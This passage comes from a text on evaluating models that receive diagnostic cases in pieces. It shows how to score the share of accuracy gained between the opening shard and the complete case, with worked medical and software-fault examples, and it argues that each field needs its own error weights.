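The tester can get the opening-only score without another arm by asking the model for its best guess after the first shard. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 40% of patients from the opening, 80% after fixed release and 90% from the complete case. It has gained 40 of the 50 points between the opening and the complete case, or 80%. If the same model identifies 5% of software faults from the alert, 45% after fixed release and 60% from the complete evidence, it has gained 40 of 55 points, or 73%. This measure becomes unstable when the complete case adds little to the opening, because the denominator is close to zero.

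Even this share gives every wrong answer the same weight. A missed cancer counts as much as a misdiagnosed fault on a shopping site, though an engineer can often undo a bad repair in minutes. The fields can use the same four arms, records and definitions, but each needs its own weights for errors and delay, and its own ranking of models.
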